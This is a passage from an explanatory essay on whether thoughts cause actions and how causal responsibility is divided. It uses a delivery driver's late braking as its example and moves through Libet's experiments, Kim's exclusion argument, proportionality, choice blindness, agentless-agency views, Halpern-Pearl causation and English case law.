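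Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that precedes voluntary movements. When people hadn't planned ahead, it began on average about 550 milliseconds before their muscles became active. They reported becoming aware of the wish to move only about 200 milliseconds before the muscle activity. Libet concluded that the brain had initiated the act roughly a third of a second before the person was aware of wanting it, although he thought the person could still veto it.

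This inference assumes that the start of the readiness potential is the start of the act. The signal is too faint to see reliably on a single trial, so Libet averaged about 40 trials. He aligned them at the moment of movement, so the average could not include trials without movement.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, showed that this procedure could produce a gradual rise from random activity. In their model, a quantity x changes in small time steps of length Δt:

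Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

The term I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls x back down more strongly as x grows. Without noise, x would settle at I/k. Noise makes it wander around that level, and the person moves when x happens to cross a threshold.

If I is 0.1 and k is 0.5 per second, x hovers around 0.2. Suppose the threshold is 0.3. Because x changes gradually, it was usually above 0.2 shortly before it crossed. Averaged over many runs that end at the threshold, x is roughly 0.2 + 0.1 × e^(−0.5t) at t seconds before the crossing, ignoring a small correction for runs that would have crossed earlier. That gives 0.21 at four seconds, 0.24 at two and 0.26 at one. No process started a few seconds before the movement and built up to it in any of the runs, although the average curve looks as if one did.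 Similarly, the average price of a share in the days before each record high will show a rise, even if the price moves at random.

Schurger and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people again waited to move at a time of their own choosing, but an unpredictable click occasionally told them to move at once. If x wanders, some clicks will arrive when it is already close to the threshold, and people should respond faster to those. As predicted, the fastest responses followed a slow build-up of negative voltage that had begun before the click. This build-up can't have been preparation for answering the click, because people couldn't predict when it would come.

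On this model, the brain commits to moving when x crosses the threshold, which happens shortly before the movement and close to the time at which people say they felt the wish to move. The brain therefore does not decide long before the person is aware of the decision.

The model has greatly weakened Libet's conclusion, but researchers haven't agreed on a replacement. A fit to the average doesn't prove that individual trials look like the model, since a real process of preparation that started at a different time on each trial could also produce a smooth average. Some researchers still regard the signal as preparation. Kong calls its interpretation debated and takes it to reflect preparation and emerging commitment, but she doesn't equate it with the decision or the experience of deciding. Researchers now mainly disagree about how much of the build-up is noise and how much is preparation,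 and few of the proposed answers require an unconscious decision half a second in advance.

It is also unclear how much the signal matters outside such tasks. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between pairs of charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity might get $1,000, and in others both would get $500 regardless. The usual readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference and was largely absent before the ones with consequences. Chance fluctuations may well settle a choice when there is no reason to prefer one option, but something else seems to settle it when there are reasons.

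The driver at the crossing had a reason to brake, and when to brake depended on the cyclist. The driver's decision is therefore closer to that of the rats listening to clicks than to that of Libet's volunteers. In such a case, the signal that reaches the threshold is mostly evidence about the road. A driver who brakes late may have had too little evidence, may have needed too much before braking, or may have committed to carrying on before the cyclist came into view.

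## Whether thoughts cause actions

After the collision, the driver might say, "I braked late because I thought I could make it." This appears to name a cause, but James would deny that it does, partly because neuroscientists have found no separate deciding stage in the brain. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a doubt that no brain recording could remove. It applies to any thought that depends on a brain without being identical to a brain state, whether or not the brain has a deciding stage.

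### Reasons as causes

In the 1950s and 1960s, several philosophers denied that reasons cause actions. They argued that a cause must be independent of its effect, whereas wanting to do something and doing it are linked by the meanings of the words. Davidson replied in 1963 that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action without doing it for that reason. Suppose the driver had two reasons to carry on at the crossing: the quota, and a fragile parcel that sudden braking might break. Either reason would make sense of carrying on. If the driver carried on only because of the quota, something must distinguish that reason from the other, and Davidson's answer is that it caused the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now reject non-causal theories of reasons, and Davidson's critique of those theories is the most influential.

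On his early view, a reason consists of a desire and a belief. Here, the driver wants to finish the round on time and believes "I can make it." Together, these make carrying on look sensible to the driver, but not braking late, which the driver never aimed to do. The driver's explanation therefore has two steps. The thought led to carrying on, and carrying on left too little time to brake.

A belief and a desire can cause a movement without the person acting on them, as Davidson himself showed. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the very movement that would get him what he wants, but he hasn't let go intentionally. Similarly, the thought "I can make it" might excite a driver so much that their leg stiffens on the accelerator.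 Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out how a belief and a desire must cause a movement for it to be intentional, though later philosophers have proposed several accounts. All of these accounts assume that thoughts can cause movements, which Kim's argument gives reason to doubt.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim argues against nonreductive physicalism. On this view, people's thoughts depend entirely on their brains, so their thoughts can't differ unless something physical differs too. But a thought isn't identical with any particular brain state, because different brain states could realise the same thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls Kim's argument the leading objection to this view. The argument applies to the driver as follows.

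1. The late braking was a physical event, and it had a sufficient physical cause, the neural pattern N1.
2. The thought "I can make it" depended on N1 but was distinct from it.
3. If one thing is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct that depends on it also causes that effect.
4. So the thought did not cause the late braking.

(N1 is sufficient only if the nerves, leg and brakes work as usual. Fuller versions of the argument also make an exception for cases with two separate sufficient causes, such as two bullets that hit a victim at once.)

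Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, illustrates the idea behind premise 3 with a boy from a Ray Bradbury novel. At dawn the boy points at the town, and as he does, windows light up and the courthouse clock booms. The clock's machinery already guarantees the boom, so his pointing contributes nothing to it. If N1 guarantees the late braking, the thought likewise seems to contribute nothing to the braking.

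*What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism* (2023) explains that Kim took mental causes for granted and gave up the claim that they are irreducible to physical ones. If the thought simply is N1, it moves the foot because N1 does. But the driver could presumably think "I can make it" on Monday and again on Tuesday with somewhat different neurons firing, and it would be strange to call these different thoughts for that reason. Many critics therefore keep premise 2 and attack premise 3.

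### The pigeon trained to peck at red

Yablo's main counterexample is a pigeon, Sophie, that has learned to peck at red targets and no others. She pecks at a scarlet target. Its being scarlet is sufficient for the peck, and its being red depends on its being scarlet. Premise 3 then implies that its redness played no part in causing the peck, which is very hard to believe, since she would have pecked at a crimson target too.

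Yablo concludes that a cause should be proportional to its effect. "Scarlet" contains more than the pecking required, and "coloured" contains too little to bring it about. To make this precise, he says that x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. A proportional cause meets two conditions:

- none of its parts screens it off from the effect;
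- it screens off anything that has it as a part.

"Part" has an unusual sense here. Driving home is part of speeding home, because speeding home is driving home plus something extra. In the same way, being red is part of being scarlet, and it screens off being scarlet from the peck. Yablo treats a thought as part of the neural state that realises it. If the driver would still have braked late with the same thought but a different neural pattern, the thought screens off N1 and is the better candidate for the cause.

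*Crimson brain, red mind* disputes the comparison with colours. A surface can't be scarlet and crimson all over, but the paper argues that the brain states that realise a mental state need not exclude one another in this way. Proportionality doesn't depend on the comparison, though, and the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober raise a more damaging objection. Suppose a quantity Y depends on X and equals 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If X is in fact 3, it would be odd to deny that this made Y equal 6 merely because 22 would have done so too.

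The philosopher James Woodward accepts this point in *Proportionality* (2021) and weakens the principle. He distinguishes causal claims that are false from those that are true but leave something out. "The target's colour made Sophie peck" is false, because it implies that she would peck at blue. "The target's being scarlet made her peck" is true, but it omits that she would also peck at other reds. True claims can leave out more or less, so proportionality helps us choose the better of two. On this version, N1 and the thought both caused the late braking. This is enough to answer Kim's argument, which requires N1 to exclude the thought as a cause.

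### Which changes would alter the braking

List and the philosopher Peter Menzies defend a stricter view in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*.

On a difference-making account of causation, one condition causes another only if the effect is present in the closest possible situations that contain the cause and absent in the closest ones that don't.

Their example is a drug that cures patients at 150 mg or more and does nothing at lower doses. If a patient takes 150 mg and recovers, the cause is a dose of at least 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" is too broad, because 100 mg would have failed, and "exactly 150 mg" is too narrow, because 200 mg would also have worked.

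List and Menzies apply the test to research by the neuroscientist Richard Andersen, who recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used these recordings to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It relied on average firing rates, and very different sequences of firing can have the same average, so the same intention can be realised by many firing patterns. If the monkey's neurons had fired in a slightly different order, it would still have had the same intention and made the same reach. They conclude that the intention, not the exact firing pattern, caused the reach.

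Suppose that any of three patterns, N1, N2 or N3, could have realised the driver's thought, and that N1 occurred. A fourth pattern, N4, realises the thought "I'd better stop". The table compares two imaginary drivers. In the ordinary driver, N1, N2 and N3 all affect the leg in the same way. In the unusual driver, only N1 also slows the command to brake.

| Change | Still thinks "I can make it"? | Ordinary driver brakes | Unusual driver brakes |
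|---|---|---|---|
| None (N1 occurs) | Yes | Late | Late |
| N2 replaces N1 | Yes | Late | In time |
| N3 replaces N1 | Yes | Late | In time |
| N4 replaces N1 | No | In time | In time |

For the ordinary driver, the braking changes only when the thought changes, so the thought is the difference-maker. N1 is not, because N2 or N3 would have led to the same late braking. This reverses Kim's argument, since the thought now excludes the neural pattern as a cause. For the unusual driver, N1 is the difference-maker, because the thought can occur without late braking.

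The thought and its neural basis can also both make a difference. If N2 and N3 would require a much larger change in the unusual driver's brain, we might not count situations with them among the closest. Every close situation with the thought would then contain N1 and late braking, so the thought would make a difference as well as N1. Whether a thought excludes its neural basis, or the reverse, therefore depends on the particular brain, although premise 3 was supposed to settle the question for every brain.

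Much then depends on which situations count as close. Lewis held that no other situation is as close to the actual one as it is to itself. List and Menzies, who adapt his account of "would have" statements, allow several that are. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) objects that this adds an unexplained adjustable setting. List and Menzies's conclusion that N1 didn't cause the ordinary driver to brake is also rather strong, since a neuroscientist could trace the signal from N1 down to the leg. Woodward's milder version avoids this problem because it lets both the neuroscientist and the driver be right.

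Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, raises a related problem for any theory in which thoughts and their neural bases compete as causes. He argues that some mental states cause effects to which they aren't proportional, and that theories without such competition can allow for this. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* goes further, advising defenders of mental causation not to rely on proportionality at all.

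### Changing the thought and keeping the brain fixed

The table replaces one thought with another by replacing N1 with N4. A critic can object that this tests the neural pattern as much as the thought. To test the thought alone, an experimenter would have to change it while holding fixed everything else that could affect the braking, including the neural pattern, which is impossible because the thought depends on the pattern. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner used this point to argue that interventionist theories of causation give thoughts no defence against exclusion.

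Woodward answers that an experimenter needs to hold fixed only what could stay fixed while the cause changes. Economists accept that the price of petrol affects how much people drive, although nobody can change the price without changing what is on signs and in tills. This seems fair, because the critic's demand would rule out almost every cause that depends on something smaller. An experimenter could also run the reverse test, at least in principle, by replacing N1 with N2 and checking whether a driver who still thinks "I can make it" still brakes late.

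Kim also answered that his argument concerned causation as production, in which a cause generates its effect, and that this is stronger than making a difference. List and Menzies ask what production amounts to. If it means only that the effect reliably follows, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to get pregnant. But that example is no objection for someone who thinks of production as the exercise of a physical power. *Nonreductive physicalism or emergent dualism* defends Kim's argument in roughly those terms, and says that the argument depends on a theory of causal powers that Kim never acknowledged.

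The dispute is therefore largely about what "cause" means. To ask what would have prevented the late braking is to ask what made a difference to it, and in the ordinary driver the thought did make a difference. It remains open whether the thought also has a power of its own, and it's hard to see what observation could decide this. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that Kim relies on a contentious view of causation, but thinks List and Menzies put too much weight on whether an effect depends on how the mental state is realised.

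### Neural mechanisms and the meaning of a thought

Potter and Mitchell (2025), in *Beyond Mechanism*, find similar assumptions in neuroscience. With optogenetics, a technique that uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off, researchers can make an animal feed or flee, and they often say that the neurons "drive" the behaviour. Potter and Mitchell argue that this way of speaking encourages three reductions:

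- from thoughts and decisions to neural mechanisms;
- from the whole brain to some of its parts;
- from an animal's history to its present state.

Activating a neuron has its effect only because of how other neurons respond. Each neuron's connections determine which inputs make it fire, and learning changes which ones do. Potter and Mitchell borrow a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske between triggering causes, which start a process, and structuring causes, which explain why that trigger leads to that result. When a car starts, turning the key is the triggering cause and the wiring is a structuring cause. For the driver at the crossing, the trigger might be seeing a gap, and the structuring causes might include hundreds of earlier gaps that turned out to be long enough.

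They also argue that neurons often respond to averages or broad patterns in their inputs and ignore the details. A brain with noisy components would need to work this way to be reliable. If so, most real drivers resemble the ordinary driver in the table, in whom N1, N2 and N3 have the same effect. They add that, because of noise, the fine detail of a brain state doesn't fully determine what happens next, which leaves room for larger patterns to matter. That step is weaker, because even if chance settles part of the outcome, it doesn't follow that the thought settles it.

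Their most ambitious claim is that thoughts affect behaviour because of what they mean, and that this meaning comes from the organism's past. One objection is that an exact copy of the driver, assembled a minute ago, would have the same connections and brake at the same moment, even though it had no past to give its neural patterns a meaning. Yablo replies to a similar objection that it assumes too strict a rule, on which a cause must screen off every rival and no rival may screen it off. Under that rule, the nerve signal would replace the thought as the cause, the muscle would replace the nerve signal, and nothing could cause anything even a moment later. The copy shows that the driver's past isn't needed for the movement, but the past still explains why the driver had those connections.

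Burnston, in *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, argues that no single brain state plays the whole role of an intention in theories like Davidson's, which is a problem for anyone who talks about "the" neural pattern behind a thought. In those theories, an intention results from deliberation, has an abstract content and controls a particular movement. But "grasp the ice cream" doesn't specify a grip, or even whether the ice cream is in a cone or a bowl. Burnston draws on Cisek's idea that possible movements compete, and argues that abstract thoughts bias this competition without determining the result. The thought "I can make it" might have biased the driver towards carrying on without directly controlling the foot. It would still have made a difference if the driver would otherwise have braked.

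### When people misreport why they acted

Even if thoughts can cause actions, the driver may be wrong about which thought caused this one. Psychologists have shown that people easily make such mistakes. In their 1999 "I Spy" study, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested 51 students, each paired with someone secretly working for the experimenters. The two rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse, moved a cursor over a picture of many small objects, and stopped it about every 30 seconds. The student heard words through headphones, including the names of some of the objects.

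On four stops, the accomplice steered the cursor to a chosen object. The student heard the object's name 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students then rated how much they had intended the stop, from 0 to 100. Ratings for these forced stops averaged about 52 and were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than at the other two times. A well-timed thought apparently made people feel responsible for someone else's movement. Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Wegner found a related effect in 2005, when they briefly flashed the position where a moving square was about to stop. Because they used a different task, their result extends the finding but doesn't directly replicate it.

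Wegner concluded that people feel they have willed an action when a thought comes just before it, fits it and no other cause is apparent. He also held that conscious intentions only preview actions and don't cause them. The study supports the first conclusion much better than the second. A rating of 52 doesn't show firm conviction, and the students really did share control of the mouse. More importantly, people can be wrong about whether an intention caused one action even if intentions do cause others. People sometimes press a disconnected lift button and think they have closed the doors, but other buttons work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers now widely reject Wegner's model even as an account of the feeling of control, which also seems to depend on comparing a movement with the brain's predictions about it.

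In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a more striking mistake, in which people explained choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only about 13% of these trials, or about 26% when including those who later said they had suspected something. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. One praised a woman's earrings, although the woman originally chosen wore none.

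The same laboratory later found this "choice blindness" in experiments that didn't use photographs. Shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas in a supermarket noticed no more than about a third of the swaps. In a survey of moral opinions, the researchers secretly reversed two statements, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversed versions. Many went on to argue for the opposite of their original answers.

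A participant can't have chosen a face because of earrings it didn't have. People can therefore give a sincere, fluent explanation that is false, so a driver's account after a collision deserves caution. But the experiments don't show what did cause the choice. The participant may have picked the face because of a thought about her smile and then forgotten it. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued from many cases of invented reasons that people infer their own motives much as an observer would, though they accepted that these inferences are often correct.

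In a follow-up to the face experiment, participants chose again between the same faces and were more likely to prefer the one they had been tricked into defending. Believing that they had chosen it, or giving reasons for it, apparently affected their later choice, which counts against the idea that such thoughts do nothing.

### Whether thoughts need a thinker

If thoughts cause actions, the driver may seem to have nothing left to do. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1986 that actions viewed from outside become a series of events, and nobody appears to be their source. From this viewpoint, a belief and a desire occur, a foot moves, and the driver is only the place where this happens. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

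Velleman illustrates this worry by imagining that he meets a friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, he raises his voice, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had already produced a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his words harsher. His desires and intention caused the break, arguably in a suitable way, yet he feels that they caused it without his participation. In Velleman's account, the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the role of the agent. It would have reinforced whichever motive seemed best supported by reasons, but it played no part here.

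Mele thinks such cases show at most a "shrinking agent", since the man is still the one shouting. Bratman takes a middle position, on which a person's long-term policies about which desires to treat as reasons can represent the person's own standpoint, because they connect the parts of a life over time. A driver with a policy of never treating the quota as a reason at crossings would have broken it by carrying on, but would still have been the one who carried on.

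Nagel held that we can understand agency only from the practical standpoint of someone deciding. Critics reply that this avoids the question of how a person controls anything in a world of events. Other philosophers say the agent is itself a cause, in addition to any thoughts. C. D. Broad raised a problem with this view in 1952. The driver existed all morning, so the driver's existence can't explain why the foot moved at that moment. An explanation has to include something that changed, such as a thought or the sight of the cyclist. Adding the driver as a further cause then seems to explain little more.

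Potter and Mitchell also want to keep the agent without adding it as a separate item. They hold that when the whole brain weighs its goals, memories and present input and settles on an action, this process is the organism deciding. That fits Mele's view that the agent is the human being, and it suggests that the agent seems to disappear because of where we direct our attention. Similarly, someone can describe a football match by listing each player's movements without mentioning the team, even though the team is still there.

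### Deeds without a doer

Some philosophers accept that there is no agent. The fifth-century Buddhist scholar Buddhaghosa taught that there are deeds but no doer, and that people who look for one find only mental and physical events that give rise to others. He compares a person to a puppet that walks by means of wood and strings and only seems to take an interest in where it is going. In his commentary on a discourse about mindfulness, he asks who walks when a monk walks, and answers that no being does. The thought "I shall go" arises and sets off a motion within the body, which carries the body forward.

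Buddhaghosa therefore keeps the causal link from thought to bodily movement that James removes, but he denies that the thought has an owner. His view also avoids the problem of the disappearing agent, because he holds that there was never an agent.

Friedrich Nietzsche reached a similar formula in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), for different reasons. He observed that people say lightning flashes, as if the lightning were one thing and the flash something it did. In the same way, they place a "doer" behind each deed. He thought this fiction served a moral purpose, because it let the weak blame the strong for being strong, as though a neutral self behind the strength were free to hold it back.

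The comparison with lightning works less well for drivers. Lightning is nothing apart from the flash, but the driver existed before the collision and has braked in time at other crossings. Something persists from one action to the next, even if it's only a living body with habits. Nietzsche's argument is more persuasive against a self that is separate from all its motives and chooses freely among them. Mele's human being is not a self of that kind, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

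Present-day Buddhist philosophers disagree about what follows. *Buddhist Perspectives on Free Will: Agentless Agency?* (2017), edited by Rick Repetti, includes several of them. Mark Siderits distinguishes ultimate terms, in which there are only causally connected events, from everyday terms, in which there are persons who choose, so determinism among the events doesn't contradict what we say about persons. Charles Goodman treats agency as an illusion but thinks some people may benefit from believing in it. Repetti holds that meditation can increase a person's control over impulses even though no self exercises that control. A driver who had practised noticing "I can make it" as a passing thought might have braked sooner, and this could be true whether or not the thought belonged to a self.

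Philosophers of the Nyāya school in India raised what still seems the most serious objection. They argued that someone who sees a mango and wants it because they remember the taste must be the same one who tasted it before. Otherwise, one person could remember what another tasted. Buddhists reply that the tasting, the memory and the desire belong to a single series in which earlier events cause later ones. But events in one person's mind can also cause events in another's. A manager's worry about late parcels can make a driver worry too, even though the two worries belong to different minds.

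A Buddhist therefore needs a way to say where one series of thoughts stops and another starts. A living body with its own memory would provide that boundary without requiring an owner behind the thoughts, because the driver's thoughts about the quota and about the cyclist can compete for control of the same foot, while the manager's thoughts can influence that foot only through what the driver hears.

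## How responsibility is divided along a chain of causes

A manager's worry about late parcels may be one cause of the collision. The dispatcher, who hands out each day's parcels at the depot, and whoever set the quota may also have contributed. An insurer or a court that wants to know how much each contributed first needs a way to tell which events caused the collision.

### The but-for test

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which one event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. The late braking passes this test because the van would otherwise have stopped before the crossing.

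The test counts far too many things as causes. This collision would also not have happened if the driver or the cyclist had never been born, or if the bicycle had never been invented.

The but-for test also leaves out some obvious causes. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) imagines two companies that pollute a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company passes the test, since neither dumped enough by itself. If it takes 50 kilograms, both fail, because either company's pollutant would have killed the fish without the other's. Each company could then defend itself by pointing to the other. If it takes 80 kilograms, only A passes, although Halpern notes that the law would typically want to count B as a contributing cause.

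### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that deals with such cases. An actual cause is a cause of one particular event, such as this collision, and not of collisions in general. They published the first version of the definition in *Causes and Explanations* in 2001, and Halpern published a simpler one in 2015.

In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw. Lewis's remedy for the two assassins, a chain in which each event depends on the one before, doesn't help here. Even when Suzy's rock is in mid-air, the shattering doesn't depend on it, because Billy's is right behind.

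The model has five variables: Suzy throws, Billy throws, Suzy's rock hits, Billy's rock hits, and the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and hers hasn't already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Every variable is in fact 1, except that "Billy's rock hits" is 0. To test a candidate cause:

1. Check that the candidate and the outcome both happened.
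2. Choose any of the other variables, or none, and freeze them at the values they actually had. Then change the candidate. It passes if the outcome disappears for at least one choice of frozen variables.
3. Remove anything the candidate doesn't need. "Suzy throws and sneezes" is not a cause, because "Suzy throws" passes without the sneeze.

To test Suzy's throw, we freeze "Billy's rock hits" at 0 and suppose that she doesn't throw. Then neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits whichever variables we freeze, so his throw is not a cause.

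The 2001 version allowed the tester to give other variables values they didn't actually have, and added a condition to exclude Billy. The two versions give different results for the river when 50 kilograms is enough, though either result is better than finding no cause. In the 2001 version, each company is a cause, because its pollution would have mattered if the other had dumped nothing. In the 2015 version, the cause is the two companies' dumping together, and each company's share is only "part of a cause".

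Neither version excludes the driver's birth. Halpern proves that anything that passes the but-for test counts as a cause in every version, so a modeller can exclude the birth only by leaving it out of the model. The choice of variables can also change whether other events count as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If the model includes only which track the switch selects, the flip is not a cause of the train's arrival. If it has separate variables for "the train went left" and "the train went right", we can hold "went left" at 0 and suppose that she didn't flip the switch. The train then takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause.

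Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock respond by ignoring imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened. A train that vanishes when the switch points left is abnormal, so the flip no longer counts as a cause. This works well for the train example, but it's less clear that it would exclude the driver's birth, since a world in which one particular person was never born isn't abnormal.

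### Degrees of responsibility

On these definitions, something either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the 2001 version to define a degree of responsibility. If something is a cause, its degree is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

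Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. If one voter switches, the candidate still wins by 10 to 1. But if five others switch first, the result is 6 to 5, and that voter can change it alone. The number of others who must switch first, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), is 1/6. If the result were 1,001 to 0, each voter's degree would be 1/501. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters could have changed it alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five losing voters have a degree of 0.

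These degrees do not add up to a fixed total. They sum to 11/6 for the eleven unanimous voters and to 6 for the six who won narrowly. Many people can have a degree of 1 at once, because it means that the outcome depended on that person as things stood.

Chockler and Halpern separately define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should expect their action to have, given their beliefs before acting. In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman's degree of responsibility for the death is 1 and everyone else's is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

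If a driver thinks the chance of a cyclist being on the crossing is 1 in 500, and carrying on would certainly hit anyone there, the driver's degree of blame for the collision is 1/500. That seems far too lenient if one glance would have revealed the cyclist. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect. The doctor's blame is 0 when judged by the doctor's actual beliefs, but high when judged by the beliefs the doctor should have had. The formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use, and lawyers can argue about that. Chockler and Halpern also say that neither measure is moral responsibility, since both leave out what people intended and what else they could have done.

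### The driver, the dispatcher and the quota-setter

The degrees of responsibility for the collision depend on facts that the driver's story doesn't include. The two versions below add those facts, and both have a cyclist on the crossing.

- **One chain.** The quota-setter sets a tight quota. To meet it, the dispatcher loads too many parcels, and because of the load the driver brakes late. Without any one of these steps, the later ones would not have happened.
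- **Two pressures.** The quota would have made the driver brake late by itself. So would a phone call in which the dispatcher tells the driver to hurry, and the dispatcher would have made that call whatever the quota was.

| | One chain | Two pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, for braking late | 1 | 1 |
| Dispatcher | 1 | 1/2 |
| Quota-setter | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 |

In the second model, an easier quota would have prevented the collision only if the dispatcher had also stayed off the phone. One other thing has to change, so k is 1 for the quota. By the same reasoning, k is also 1 for the dispatcher.

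Investigators could look for evidence favoring one model by checking, for example, how the driver brakes on days with a tight quota and no phone calls. They might find that this driver brakes late even on days with no calls and an easy quota. In that case neither pressure made a difference, and the dispatcher and the quota-setter both have a degree of responsibility of 0.

A person's degree of responsibility doesn't depend on how far along the chain they are from the outcome. In the first model, the person who set the quota months ago in another city has the same degree of responsibility as the driver, and adding more links between them wouldn't lower it. Many people would find that odd, which is one reason to doubt that the measure captures everything they mean by responsibility.

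The number of agents in the model does matter. Suppose that a committee of seven decides by majority and votes unanimously for the quota. The committee, modelled as a single variable, has a degree of responsibility of 1. Each member, modelled separately, has a degree of only 1/4, because three others would have to switch before one vote became decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) includes a related case in which one voter casts a block of eight votes. That voter has a degree of 1, while a smaller voter has 1/2, because the smaller voter becomes decisive if the large block splits four to four. So whether an employer is treated as one agent or several affects how responsible it is, just as the position of the driver's boundary affected which option was best.

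Using these degrees to decide penalties also creates a practical problem, because people could reduce their own penalties by making sure that someone else was pressuring the driver too. The quota-setter's degree, for example, falls from 1 to 1/2 when a dispatcher independently applies enough pressure to cause the same harm.

*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) divides responsibility among two factors and background causes, so that the shares sum to one. Nobody can observe how a particular person would have fared without each factor, so the method averages the shares over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability given the evidence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the driver braked late only because of the quota, and a 40% chance that the driver would have done so anyway. If the quota gets all the responsibility in the first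 case and the background causes get it all in the second, their average shares are 0.6 and 0.4. An insurer dividing a bill needs shares like these, but Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility are more useful for finding whose change of behaviour would have prevented the harm.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines responsibility among several agents whose actions have uncertain results, taking into account what each agent was able to do. It also considers how agents should choose if they care about both their expected rewards and the responsibility they may incur. It adds degrees of responsibility to a formal language for describing such systems, and shows that this makes checking statements in the language no harder, in a standard technical sense. A dispatcher who reasoned this way might give up some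 speed to avoid a likely share of the responsibility for a collision.

### The accordion effect

The tables treat "late braking" as the driver's action, but people would more naturally say that the driver hit a cyclist. In *Action and Responsibility* (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg called this flexibility the accordion effect. We can squeeze the description of an act down to a bodily movement or stretch it to include the act's effects. If Peter opens a door and this startles Paul, we can say that Peter startled Paul. Similarly, the driver pressed a pedal too late, failed to stop the van, hit a cyclist and, if the cyclist was badly hurt, injured someone. On Davidson's view, these all describe one action and differ only in which effects they include.

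Davidson thought the accordion effect applied only to agents. If someone swings a bat and the ball breaks a window, that person broke the window. We don't say the bat's movement broke it, even though that movement caused the breakage. The effect also works for results that nobody intended, so "the driver hit a cyclist" can be true whether or not the driver meant to.

The accordion effect usually stops at another person's action. It sounds false to say that the quota-setter hit a cyclist, even in the first model, where the quota-setter's degree of responsibility is 1. But this depends partly on the verb. A general can destroy a city without firing a shot, and the employer delivers parcels although only drivers carry them to the door. Ordinary language is therefore an uncertain guide to how far responsibility reaches. Courts need a more reliable one, because the verdict can depend on whether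 a defendant "killed" someone or only "supplied" them with something.

### Where the law stops the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts follow common-sense principles of causation. The most important is that we trace a harm back through physical events until we reach a free, deliberate and informed act, but we don't normally trace it through that act to something earlier. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. If a breeze spreads the flames, he caused the forest fire, but if the flames are dying when a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, the second man caused it.

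The House of Lords, then the highest court for England and Wales, applied this principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. The Lords had to decide when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely injects the drug, and they answered: "In the case of a fully-informed and responsible adult, never." They quashed the conviction, though Kennedy remained guilty of supplying the drug. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, Kennedy's degree of responsibility would be 1 if Bosque would have survived without that syringe.

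In *R v Pagett* (1983), the Court of Appeal upheld David Pagett's conviction for manslaughter. He had used a pregnant teenager as a shield while he fired a shotgun at police officers, who fired back and killed her. The officers fired knowingly, but the court held that a reasonable act of self-defence, or one done in carrying out a legal duty, is not free in the relevant sense and so does not break the chain of causation.

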